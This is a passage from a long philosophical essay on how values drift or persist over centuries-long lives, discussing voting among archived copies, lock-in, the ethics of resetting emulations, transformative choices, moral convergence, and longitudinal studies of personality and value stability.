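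If the copies wait too long to vote, the vote can go against the original values. If each copy independently has a 60% chance of having drifted, most of a group of five will have drifted 68% of the time, and most of a group of 101 about 98% of the time.

This assumes that the drifted copies all vote the same way. If they have drifted in different directions along a single scale, such as how much weight to give to animals, voting works much better because the outcome tends to follow the middle copy. After 500 years of random drift, a typical copy would be 2.2 units from where it started, but the middle copy out of a hundred would usually be within about 0.3 units of the start. Voting could not protect Tom's copies from a society that was steadily changing them all in the same way, because the middle copy would move with the others.

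Voting also works less well when there are thousands of possible plans, because each copy may favour a different one. Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting a few copies propose plans and requiring a majority to approve them as safe. And a vote can't distinguish a copy whose values have drifted from one who has noticed a moral mistake that the others missed, since both would be outvoted.

### Briefing a mind from the past

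A judge restored from a saved copy has values that haven't drifted, but he doesn't know what has happened since he was saved. He needs a briefing before he can decide anything, and the briefing may change his values.

If someone had saved a copy of the woman born in 1526 when she was thirty, they could wake it today and ask whether England's values had drifted. She might well be appalled if they told her in a few sentences that the burnings had stopped and that most people no longer went to Mass. But such a short briefing would leave out facts she would consider important. If she also learned about the wars of religion and met kind, honest neighbours of several faiths and none, she might come to think the change was for the better. That could take years, and by the end she would no longer be quite the woman they had saved. In the random-walk model, a week's briefing would move her values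 0.014 units, and ten years of it about 0.3.

The people who write the briefing also have a great deal of power. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a summary that omits something crucial can easily make a good decision sound terrible. They suggest waking many copies and briefing them differently, with the evidence and arguments in different orders. Some copies can also advise on what the others should hear, and then all of them can discuss the question. Finnveden and colleagues think this would remove much of the arbitrariness, but perhaps not all of it. Ten arguments can come in more than 3.6 million orders, so even a very rich institution would probably try only a sample.

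*The Age of Em* describes a sealed "safe" that would help with part of the problem. Two copies enter, one shows the other what it knows, and a single yes or no comes out. The Tom of 300 could use a safe to explain himself to a copy of the Tom of sixty without changing the archived original. But the answer could still result from clever persuasion, and nobody outside could check.

Finnveden and colleagues give three signs that a better-informed mind may have drifted, and Ruth's history shows how each would work.

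The clearest sign of changed values is a contradiction of what the original said. If Ruth recorded at thirty that she cared about animal suffering for its own sake, and said at eighty that it didn't matter, any sensible listener would see the conflict.

A second sign is that the original, after hearing a short but faithful summary, is confident that the later mind has broken a rule she never wanted broken. Ruth at thirty would probably react this way if told that she would one day order lamb. If the lamb had been grown from cultured cells, her alarm would be false, because the summary had left out the one fact that mattered to her. To prevent this, the institution would need to define "faithful" strictly or tell the original to object only when she was very sure.

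A verdict is also suspect if it depends on something the judges themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. Suppose half the copies of Ruth read about painless death and then visited a slaughterhouse, while the other half did the reverse. If only the first group concluded that killing animals was acceptable, neither group should trust its conclusion very much. But if every copy reached the same new view in either order, this test wouldn't show whether they had found a good argument or just one that works on anybody with Ruth's brain.

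When the copies can't agree, an institution that fears drift can drop the question, choose a safe but mediocre option, and use simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from everyone. At the extreme, it could forbid philosophy and then new technology, so that no unfamiliar question arose. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would go so far. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, though they can't identify and rule out every possible source. They are most confident about a society that gives up growth and stays on Earth, which would keep its values largely by never learning anything that might challenge them.

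### Making stability last

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, builds on this scheme. He imagines a world power that makes an AI system the guardian of its constitution and reloads the original system from time to time to check on later versions that have kept learning. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. The ghosts would need a long briefing on the past two centuries before they could rule on many Supreme Court cases.

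MacAskill is less happy than his predecessors with the term "lock-in", because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In many of the cases that worry him, the people in charge could change their minds but never do. He prefers "path-dependence", meaning that history could easily have gone another way, but the way it went has effects that last for a large part of a civilisation's life. Those effects can include continuing change, because a set of values may contain a procedure for its own revision. Tom could preserve such a procedure instead of a fixed list of values. He might, for example, promise to accept any change that most of his archived copies approved after a year of debate. His values in 500 years could then be very different from his values at sixty and still depend heavily on them.

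MacAskill also argues that nobody needs perfect protection at the start. A government that can secure itself for ten years may use that time to find a way of securing the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk falls. If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, six stages cover 500 years and seventeen cover a million. If every stage has a 10% chance of failure, the original values have a 53% chance of surviving the first six stages and a 17% chance of surviving all seventeen. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, their chance of surviving never falls below 81%.

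MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. But Finnveden and colleagues warn that humans have partly self-centred goals, so copies of one person can come into conflict. Every copy of Stalin would want to be in charge, and each would know how far the others might go to take power. Copies of a less ambitious man might get on better, although a thousand copies of someone who loved leisure would still have to settle who did the work.

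### What the copies are owed

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequent resets and some of their tests would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds. They suggest that engineers might design AI systems that wouldn't be harmed by such treatment. Tom's copies have human minds, so that suggestion doesn't help them.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company called OpenMind that uses brain scans from thousands of volunteers to build an emulation, Emma. It puts her in staged situations, and when she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her settings and tries again. It regularly erases her memory even when she behaves well, in case she is planning something. It also rolls her back to her most productive states. For many office jobs, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after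 a pleasant holiday. Before the company allows even a limited release, she has gone through about ten million subjective years of this in a little under two calendar years.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma, and several would apply to any scheme built on resets. The company destroys many copies, leaving nothing of the person behind. It can't easily plead self-defence, since many of those copies were harmless and any danger exists only because the company created her. It brainwashes her by deleting beliefs that conflict with its plans. It also stunts her by limiting her ability to improve herself or revise her values, and it does this for reasons unrelated to her own good.

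Writers disagree about whether a reset ends a person or only erases some of their memories. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) leaves open whether destroying an AI system that matters morally would be comparable to killing an animal, and what it would mean to switch one off for a while or to run several copies. If each reset kills someone, the scheme that replaced one 500-year-old Tom with weekly copies would involve about 26,000 deaths.

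Bradley and Saad are doubtful about keeping backups as a way to avoid this. Someone would have to decide when to make a backup and ensure that nobody ever destroyed it, and every extra copy is another person whom the company has created for its own purposes. The company also can't make up for harming one copy by being generous to another, just as a thief can't make up for a theft by giving a present to a stranger.

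Retirement might be kinder than deletion. In *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so 26,000 retired Toms running at a thousandth of human speed would cost about as much as 26 at normal speed. Each would experience slightly less than nine hours in a calendar year. Their values would still drift, though very slowly in calendar time, but this wouldn't threaten the original values as long as the retired Toms had no say in running anything.

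Tom has an advantage over Emma because he can agree to all this before anyone copies him. Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could give valid consent. The company would need her permission for the process meant to make her willing, and it couldn't inform her properly while deceiving her about her situation. Tom's friends could tell him everything in advance, and the values they protected would be his own.

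Bradley and Saad raise another difficulty, which does apply to Tom. A mind that keeps changing may stop consenting to what it once agreed to. On Monday a new copy of Tom remembers accepting deletion and still thinks it reasonable. By Friday he has made a friend and become absorbed in a problem, and he asks for another month. The managers could treat his request as a reason to reconsider the scheme, or as proof that he has started to drift. If they take the second view and delete him on schedule, the next copy will sincerely tell them that he doesn't object to being deleted.

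## The case for letting values change

Tom may be wrong to judge all his later selves by the values he held at sixty. Few people would want to live the rest of their lives by the values they had at five, or even at eighteen. If fixing his values would have been a mistake at those ages, Tom needs a reason to think it is no longer a mistake at sixty.

A girl who fixed her values at five would miss out even if she later got an adult's education. She would know that people fall in love, raise children and sit with dying friends, but she might not want to do any of it. But one reader of Armstrong's post about fixing values preferred the values of five-year-olds, who still want to be astronauts, to those of adults who mostly hope to impress their relatives and prepare for retirement. Another reader replied that small children are also very cruel and can rarely correct this without help.

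People who say it was good to outgrow a value have usually outgrown it already. In the random-walk model, every later Tom could be glad of the change, whatever values he ended up with. We therefore can't use later approval to tell growth from drift. Anyone who defends change needs some other sign of growth, either in how the person changed or in where the change was leading.

### Working towards a value

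Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains that Callard uses "aspiration" to mean a rational process in which someone works to care about something new while understanding only part of what makes it worth caring about. Her example is two students in a music class, whom Katsafanas names Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and wouldn't mind getting one without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants the grade too, but she would reject any method that didn't also help her to love music for its own sake. She can't yet say what she expects to find in a symphony, and she promises herself chocolate for listening to the end.

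Callard says Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, which combines something that appeals to her now, such as the chocolate or the grade, with the outlook she hopes to have later. Jane's values change, but they don't drift, because she chose the direction and worked toward it. A long-lived person could do this many times. Ruth might spend her second century learning to care about mathematics and her third learning to care about a religion she once found absurd.

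Katsafanas doubts that we need a special kind of reason to explain how people gain new values. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier and he noticed new things to enjoy. Eventually he loved running itself. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and those reasons changed as he did. If he is right, a person can gain a new terminal value without ever doing anything their existing desires didn't support.

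A more serious difficulty for long lives is that people often change without aspiring to. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, imagines getting up early because it is the only time she can exercise, then going to work early because she is awake, and discovering that she has become a morning person without ever setting out to be one. She also points out that someone trying to like yoga may not know whether they feel relaxed or are only telling themselves so. If most changes over 500 years happened this way, aspiration would explain only the growth that people worked for.

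We also can't use the concept of aspiration to determine which values are worth acquiring. Callard argues that people can aspire only to something good, so a would-be gangster is merely ambitious. Thomason replies with the example of Motörhead, a rock band whose singer wanted it to be the dirtiest in the world. The band could have worked at this as earnestly as Jane works at music, but on Callard's view, we would have to decide whether there was anything good in that goal before we could call its pursuit aspiration.

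Katsafanas also notices that Callard's aspirants all have models to follow. Jane can watch people who already love music. At 300, the woman born in 1526 would have nobody older to learn from, and a fast upload might have centuries more experience than anyone outside his own small society.

Suppose Jane tries to develop a love of music by listening to it. Tom, an upload, could edit that love into himself overnight, but he would lose a useful test. If Jane listened for three years and still didn't enjoy music, she would learn something about music or about herself. A successful edit would make Tom love whatever he had chosen, even the sound of a dripping tap.

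### Choosing an outlook before having it

Jane can at least listen to music before she loves it. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) considers choices that offer no such preview. Suppose you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say it is wonderful and they would never go back, but they can't explain it to a human. You can't compare the two lives by imagining them, and your friends' praise reflects what vampires like, which may not be what you like.

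Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without it and also changes your core preferences. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, teaches you something new but doesn't change your core preferences. Having a first child, she thinks, usually does both. She recommends deciding such cases by asking whether you want to discover who you will become. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, takes her view to be that the choice is rational only if you value the discovery itself, whether the experience turns out good or bad.

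A mind that lived for centuries would get many such offers, including new senses and moods that no human has felt. If Tom always chose discovery, he would keep accepting them, and any of them might remove his interest in discovery. Callard objects that a wish to discover doesn't help you choose between two options that would both transform you. Tom would often face such choices, and the option he took first would change him before he considered the other.

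Other critics think people can know enough to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* describes a box that everyone who has looked inside is glad to have looked into, though none of them can say what it was like. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that you would then be relying on other people's verdicts, when you wanted to base your decision on what the experience would be like for you. The philosopher Sarah Moss adds that statistics about other people can't guide you unless you know you aren't an exception.

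Tom could deal with Moss's worry by sending a copy of himself to become a vampire. If the copy came back delighted, Tom would have good evidence of how he would feel afterwards. He still wouldn't know whether to become a vampire himself, because a copy of Ruth who had taken the murder pill would be just as delighted, and Ruth would be right to ignore her.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested making such decisions gradual and reversible, as couples do when they live together before marrying. A saved copy makes almost any change reversible in principle, but the vampires say they wouldn't go back, so someone who hadn't changed would have to decide whether to restore Tom's copy. Gradual change is also risky because each small step can make the next more acceptable, as with Gandhi's pills.

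### Whether long-lived minds would come to agree

A change in values may be growth when it leads towards the truth. If there are moral truths, minds with centuries to correct their mistakes might move closer to them, and so to one another. Even without such truths, reflection might lead different people to similar conclusions. Either way, Tom would have a reason to welcome a pull towards a common centre, even though it would take him away from the values he started with.

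In *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that we shouldn't expect most people with power to both adopt the correct view of what is good and be moved to act on it. The end of slavery and the spread of democracy don't show that humanity is on its way there, because we judge those changes by values they gave us, and people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, in 1890, after heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Much past progress also depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, which animals such as chickens can't do.

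More time to think might not lead people to the same values. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in different directions will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people agree about morality today partly because no one has reflected very far. Uploads could move much further from their starting values, because they could rebuild themselves in very different forms and take advice from AI systems with different personalities.

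Moral truths would not guarantee agreement either. The correct view might strike most people as alien. If believing something is right doesn't necessarily motivate people to do it, they could learn the truth and carry on as before. If it does, they might avoid learning the truth, as some people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity.

If there are no moral truths, people's values are even less likely to converge. Suppose Tom and Ruth both become classical utilitarians, who want the world to contain as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and which kinds of mind produce those experiences most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such questions "free parameters", and see no reason why people who began with different intuitions would answer them all the same way.

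Many people hope that humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this less plausible than it sounds, because what humans have in common is too vague to lead them all to the same precise view. If humans did all reach the same view, the cause would probably be something about the world, such as the strength of the arguments, and that should influence aliens too.

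MacAskill and Moorhouse set a very strict standard because they assume that a future slightly wrong in its details could lose most of its possible value. Tom can accept a less strict one. If five centuries of thought led most minds to give up cruelty but left them arguing about everything else, some of the change would still look like growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't rule out that kind of rough agreement, but their argument doesn't make it likely.

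They also doubt that people would obey their more reflective selves. If endless reflection would convince you that your partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's, you would probably still buy the birthday present. Explaining the new view to you might not help, just as you couldn't quickly convince a Sumerian priest that online privacy matters. But a long-lived person doesn't need the arguments summarised. The woman born in 1526 would have lived through the printing of newspapers, the opening of private letters by governments and the arrival of the internet, and by now she might care about online privacy as much as anyone. Long lives could remove this obstacle to acting on reflection, even if people reached different conclusions.

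### Different ways of reflecting

Whether a change in values counts as growth or drift depends on whether the earlier person would endorse it on reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value, and questions whether there is a single answer to what a person would endorse on reflection.

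Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This giant wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human could understand. He says that what they compute is a bit like happiness, mentions abstract jazz, and thinks the machines probably aren't conscious. Carlsmith could make a world of happy puppies instead, but the giant warns that this would be a ridiculous mistake. The giant may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't, or something may have gone wrong as he became a giant.

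The path a mind takes could also affect the values it ends up with. Suppose a novel contains no lies or errors of logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Someone who read it would think they had gained insight, while an altruist who hadn't read it might call it brainwashing. We would have to decide whether an idealized person should read it, and when.

Requiring full information isn't enough to choose among the ways a person's values could change, because a person can know all the facts and still not know which of two conflicting desires to give up. We could instead let people reflect in whatever way they now prefer, but they may be torn about that too, and some would prefer a method that kept them ignorant. Or we could ask which method they would prefer once idealized. That is circular, because idealizing them already requires a method, and it excludes very little, since a thoroughly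 brainwashed person may approve of brainwashing.

Carlsmith still thinks some values would be mistakes for him however he reflected, such as wanting to torture cats or spend his life eating bricks, because hardly any plausible version of him would hold them. Where the versions disagree, he thinks a person has to create their values by choosing, because there is no hidden answer to find.

If he is right, some changes are neither clearly growth nor clearly drift. Ruth might accept the argument about painless death after one sensible way of thinking it over and reject it after another. Tom could find out which of his possible changes have this problem by having copies of himself think them over in different ways. He would have good reason to trust a conclusion that all the copies reached, but if they disagreed, he would have to decide for himself. A moral realist would say that some of the copies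 had made a mistake, though Tom might have no way to tell which.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Tom has to make decisions now, knowing that a man with different values will live with the results. Pettigrew (2018) took up this problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves* after more than ten years of wondering whether to adopt a child. He knew that parenthood might make him value time with a child above time with friends, and he was unsure whether to decide by his current values or by the ones he might have as a parent.

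He proposes treating a person as a group of selves, with the current self making decisions on the group's behalf. It uses its own present beliefs, because every member wants beliefs that are true. But it takes a weighted average of the selves' values:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where u₁ is how much the first self values an outcome, w₁ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The person should choose the option with the highest expected U.

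Suppose Tom at sixty can either keep his leisure or join a fifty-year project to design a virtual city. He prefers leisure, but he knows the project would make him love the work. At thirty he was ambitious, and his long hours paid for his upload. The table shows how each self scores the two lives out of ten. At 110, Tom scores whichever life he has led.

| Option | Tom at 30 | Tom at 60 | Tom at 110 | Average with weights 0, 0.6, 0.4 | Average with weights 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
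|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the project | 8 | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Keep his leisure | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

Tom should keep his leisure if he ignores his past, but he should join the project if he moves a tenth of the weight from his present self to his thirty-year-old self. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), his summary of the book, Pettigrew argues that we owe our future selves some weight because our decisions affect them, and that we may owe our past selves some if they made sacrifices for us. He thinks these duties limit the weights but don't fix them exactly.

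That freedom matters far more in a long life. Suppose Tom expects to live to 500 and counts one self for each year from sixty onwards. If all the selves have equal weight, his present self has about 0.2% of the total. If each year counts 1% less than the one before, his present self has 1%, and the selves more than fifty years away have 59%. If each year counts 10% less, his present self has 10% and those distant selves have only 0.5%. Depending on the rate he picked, Tom could justify either constant transformation or hardly any change.

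Giving future selves most of the weight would also reward Tom for editing himself so that every later Tom gave counting pebbles a perfect ten. The present Tom would give it zero, but if every self had equal weight, his score would barely affect the average. Tom would be making the same mistake as the hedonistic agent. To avoid it, he would have to give his present self a lot of weight or exclude values he had acquired in certain ways.

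Paul has criticised the proposal too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it treats our future selves as though they were other people. She also questions whether we can compare how strongly different selves value things. A nine from Tom at 110 may not mean the same as a nine from him at sixty, and if the scales differ, the averages in the table are meaningless. Pettigrew suggests ways to match the scales, but it is still unclear whether any of them works.

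Pettigrew accepts another objection, that his rule can give different answers depending on how finely we describe the outcomes. In a simplified example, Tom is considering adopting a child, who is equally likely to turn out quiet or lively. He now scores parenthood at 2 with either kind of child, and childlessness at 1. If he adopted, he would come to score the kind of child he has at −6 and the other kind at 10, before he could tell which kind he has. Since he would think both kinds equally likely, he would still score "being a parent" at 2, the average of 10 and −6. Both selves then prefer parenthood to childlessness, so under the rule Tom should adopt. But if we list "parent of a quiet child" and "parent of a lively child" separately, the later Tom scores his actual outcome at −6. With equal weight on both selves, parenthood averages −2, and under the rule Tom should not adopt.

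Pettigrew's answer is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the person's selves will ever care about. Someone choosing for the next ten years might roughly manage that. Tom at sixty can't describe what he would care about at 500, because some of it may depend on things nobody has invented yet.

### Change within limits

Armstrong wants to allow for moral progress in his values without letting them drift too far from where they started. Limits like Goertzel's might help, but they don't specify how much drift is too much.

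In the random-walk model, Tom takes an average of L²/σ² years to first reach a limit L units from his starting point. With σ at 0.1 per √year, that is about 100 years for a limit of 1 unit and 900 years for a limit of 3. A narrow limit would therefore affect his values for most of a 500-year life, but he might never reach a wide one. If the limit only stops him from going further, he eventually becomes equally likely to be anywhere inside it. If his society were moving steadily in one direction, he could spend centuries at or near the limit, with each new Tom wishing he could go further.

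He could set different limits for different values. Carlsmith's argument suggests keeping tight limits on values that nearly every reasonable way of reflecting would preserve, such as not wanting to torture anyone, and looser limits where reflection gives no clear answer. Ruth might firmly protect her objection to suffering but allow her views about painless death to change. She would be relying on her judgement at thirty about which values to protect, and the woman of 1526 might have protected her hatred of heresy.

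Someone has to set the limits and decide whether to move them. If the original person has the final say, we return to the problem of the eighteen-year-old who governs an old man. If the current person can move the limits at will, he may keep loosening them, as Gandhi would if he alone decided how many pills were safe. Other people could enforce the limits, and families already do something similar when a relative with dementia wants something that an earlier directive rules out. But the law treats that relative as no longer competent to change the directive, whereas Tom at 300 may be wiser than anyone holding him to his old instructions.

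The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects to life sentences without parole because they prevent a judge from considering later evidence of how the prisoner has changed. A permanent limit on Tom's values has the same fault. He could instead arrange a hearing every fifty years, where versions of him from several ages would vote on whether to widen the limit. The outcome would depend on which versions took part and how many votes each had, and Tom would have to set those rules at sixty, without input from the other versions.

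## Why human values settle with age, and whether a renewed brain would unsettle them

How strong such limits would need to be depends on how much an adult's values change without them. Adults change more slowly than adolescents, perhaps because their brains become less plastic or because their lives settle. They find a job, marry, buy a house, and then hear similar opinions from much the same people for forty years. The woman whom doctors keep at thirty would lose the stability that comes from a less plastic brain, but she could still have a settled life.

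### Personality over a lifetime

Psychologists have tracked people's personalities over several decades, but no comparably long records exist for their values. Personality is someone's usual way of thinking, feeling and behaving, and we can infer little from it about what they care about. A conscientious accountant might work for a hospital or a drug cartel. Still, the personality records show how one lasting feature of a mind develops over time.

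Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 3,217 retest correlations from 152 studies. For tests taken 6.7 years apart, the average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at thirty. It levelled off at about 0.74 between fifty and seventy. Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), in *Personality Stability and Change*, did the same with 189 samples and found that stability stopped rising earlier, in young adulthood. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, found further evidence that stability declines again in old age.

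If stability depends on the age of the brain, the woman loses a little stability according to Roberts and DelVecchio's figures, and perhaps none according to the newer ones. Either way, the doctors are holding her at thirty, an age by which most of the settling has already happened.

Correlations over several decades are much lower. In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016) review earlier long-term studies and add their own, the longest they know of.

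| People | Ages | Interval | Retest correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 799 Hawaiians | 6–12 to about 50 | 40 years | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Harvard graduates | 22 to 67 | 45 years | 0.19 to 0.38 |
| 99 men | about 47 to 77 | 30 years | 0.28 to 0.74 |
| 171 Scots | 14 to 77 | 63 years | None significantly above 0 |

In about 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 fourteen-year-olds on six characteristics, including perseverance and self-confidence. Harris and colleagues traced the survivors in 2012, and 174 agreed to rate themselves and to ask someone who knew them well to rate them too. The analysis left out three who had dementia. The teachers' ratings barely predicted the later ones. Using a more complex model that allowed for each group's rating habits, the researchers estimated a correlation of 0.26 for stability of moods, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.50, and 0.22 for conscientiousness.

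Part of the problem is that different people did the rating. Even at 77, participants' self-ratings correlated only 0.26 to 0.48 with ratings from people who knew them well, so a teacher's rating from 63 years earlier was unlikely to correlate more strongly. The study also began when participants were 14, before the years of fastest change were over. The 99 men, who were already middle-aged at the start, kept their rank order much better.

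### Values over a lifetime

Most long studies of values use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges about ten types of value in a circle. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition. Concern for others lies opposite concern for one's own success and power. Participants say how important each value is to them, but not whether they care about it for its own sake. Ruth might rate security highly because she likes feeling safe, or because she wants to look after animals and couldn't do that in a war. If her rating changed, she could still have the same goals and just see a different way to achieve them.

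Very few studies have followed adults' values for a substantial part of their lives. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports only two earlier publications that did.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) analysed seven surveys of 1,599 Dutch people between 2008 and 2020. The average retest correlation was 0.53 for surveys one to three years apart and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 had already appeared at the shorter intervals, which suggests passing moods and careless answers more than lasting change. Over twelve years, the correlation was lowest in the youngest generation (0.34) and highest among baby boomers (0.47), while people born before the boom had a correlation of 0.40.

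Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked nine values at the beginning and end of the study. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.61, but a quarter of people scored below 0.47, and at least one nearly reversed the whole list. Tom could therefore predict little about his own values from an average like this.

The other publication, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), uses surveys of two groups of Germans: 7,833 people from the general population, surveyed over 26 years, and 242 peace activists and sympathisers, surveyed over 18 years. In the general population, the correlation between people's conservation values at 21 and at 23 was 0.46. Between 42 and 46 it was 0.72, even though that interval was twice as long. The activists followed this pattern less closely. Their correlation for concern for others reached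 0.69 in their early thirties, then fell to 0.48 by their mid-forties.

Retest correlations miss any change that everyone shares, because such a change leaves people's rank order the same. The activists' average rating of conservation rose from 4.67 at age 28 to 5.16 at age 46, on a scale from 0 to 8. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach the top of the scale in about another century, so the trend can't continue through a 500-year life. In the general population, the trend had begun to reverse by 2016. Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values keep developing throughout adulthood, but more slowly than before.

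A score can also stay steady because changes within it cancel out. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a survey of 80,814 people in which older participants put more weight on respect than younger ones did, but less on behaving properly. Schwartz's scheme counts both as conformity. The survey questioned each person only once, so the differences may be between generations rather than stages of life. But if people do change this way as they age, researchers who tracked only conformity would see little of it.

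People underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personality, values or preferences. Some described how they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change over the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than those a decade older reported. Faulty memory could explain some of the gap. Even so, if Tom feels at sixty that his values have stopped changing, he should be suspicious, since he probably felt the same at fifty.

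### Opinions that wobble and opinions that move

Surveys of attitudes (opinions about particular matters) help to separate lasting changes from temporary ones. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions that the same people answered three times in the US General Social Survey. If someone's answers vary only temporarily around a settled opinion, the first and second should predict the third equally well. If they change their mind for good, the second should predict the third better than the first does.

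For example, 2,259 people said whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Between the first two interviews, 257 of them switched answers. If all the switches had been short-term fluctuations, about 129 people would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good.

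Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the questions, and on the others it involved at most 5% of people. Their method doesn't count shifts that move everyone in the same direction, and it covers only a few years. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, found stronger support for lasting change in adults, but the change was still small compared with the stable differences between people.

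### Whether the correlations reach a floor

A retest correlation that falls for sixty years might keep falling to zero or might level off. Of the three models of drift described earlier, only the one that gives each person their own anchor predicts that the correlation will level off above zero. Over a 500-year life, whether it does so matters far more than whether someone's brain is thirty or sixty years old, because otherwise almost nothing would remain of people's original rank order at either brain age.

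Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) discusses an early estimate that personality has a retest correlation of 0.96 over one year. If people kept changing at the same rate, the correlation would fall to about 0.65 after ten years, 0.29 after thirty and 0.16 after 45. But most of the correlations for 99 men were above 0.29 after thirty years, and all of those for Harvard graduates were above 0.16 after 45, even though measurement error lowered them. Change in adults therefore seems to slow as the interval grows, as it would if part of each personality were lasting. Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019) cites a model in which this lasting part accounts for about 70% of the reliable differences between people.

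Nobody has a comparable estimate for values. Suppose we fit three curves to the Dutch survey, all passing through its correlations after one year and after twelve. In the first, all the differences between people fade at a constant rate. In the second, 70% of them never fade, a share taken from personality research. In the third, that 70% also fades, but takes 300 years to halve, as it might if people's anchors moved very slowly.

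| Years between surveys | Everything fades | Fixed anchors | Slowly moving anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 600 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

With sixty years of surveys, researchers could probably learn whether everything fades, but they would struggle to distinguish fixed anchors from slowly moving ones, because the two predictions differ by only 0.05. Even if they knew everything else about the curves, they would need about 1,200 people at the end of the study. Harris and colleagues started with that many and finished with 171. By year 600, though, people would still resemble their younger selves in rank if their anchors were fixed, and mostly wouldn't if their anchors moved slowly.

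Everyone in these surveys grew old and expected to die within a few decades, which is a more basic problem that a larger study would not fix. Their values might have stayed steady for sixty years partly because of either fact, and neither would be true of the woman with the young brain.

### An ageing brain or a settled life

In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin (1989) compared two accounts of how political attitudes harden. Under the "increasing persistence" hypothesis, people become gradually more resistant to change throughout their lives. Under the "impressionable years" hypothesis, they are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then quickly become resistant and stay that way. American election surveys that reinterviewed the same voters supported the impressionable years hypothesis. The oldest voters gave less consistent answers in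 one survey, but Krosnick and Alwin attributed this to random error in the voters' reports.

A quick drop followed by a long plateau fits better with the brain reaching maturity, or with people starting careers and families, than with ageing, which continues for decades after the mid-twenties. This is good news for the woman, because her doctors reverse the damage of age without undoing the changes that came with growing up.

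Young people might change more than older people just because more happens to them. *Opening "Openness to Change"* tests this with the Watergate scandal, which Americans of every age lived through together. The young were still more sensitive to it, which suggests that a settled life isn't the only reason people change less as they age. But the young also had fewer earlier scandals to compare it with, so the result doesn't show that their brains are more plastic.

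A lack of past experience would make anyone changeable, whatever the state of their brain. Suppose someone's outlook is the average of all their experience, with each year counting equally. One more year makes up about 5% of the total at age 20, but only about 0.3% at 300. A woman with three centuries of memories would then be hard to sway even if doctors had renewed her neurons and made them as plastic as a child's, because the treatment would have preserved what those cells had learned.

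But slow change adds up. Under the same assumption, her first thirty years would make up half of her outlook at sixty and only 6% at 500. If what she learned in later centuries was consistently different, she would end up far from where she started, even though no single year changed her much.

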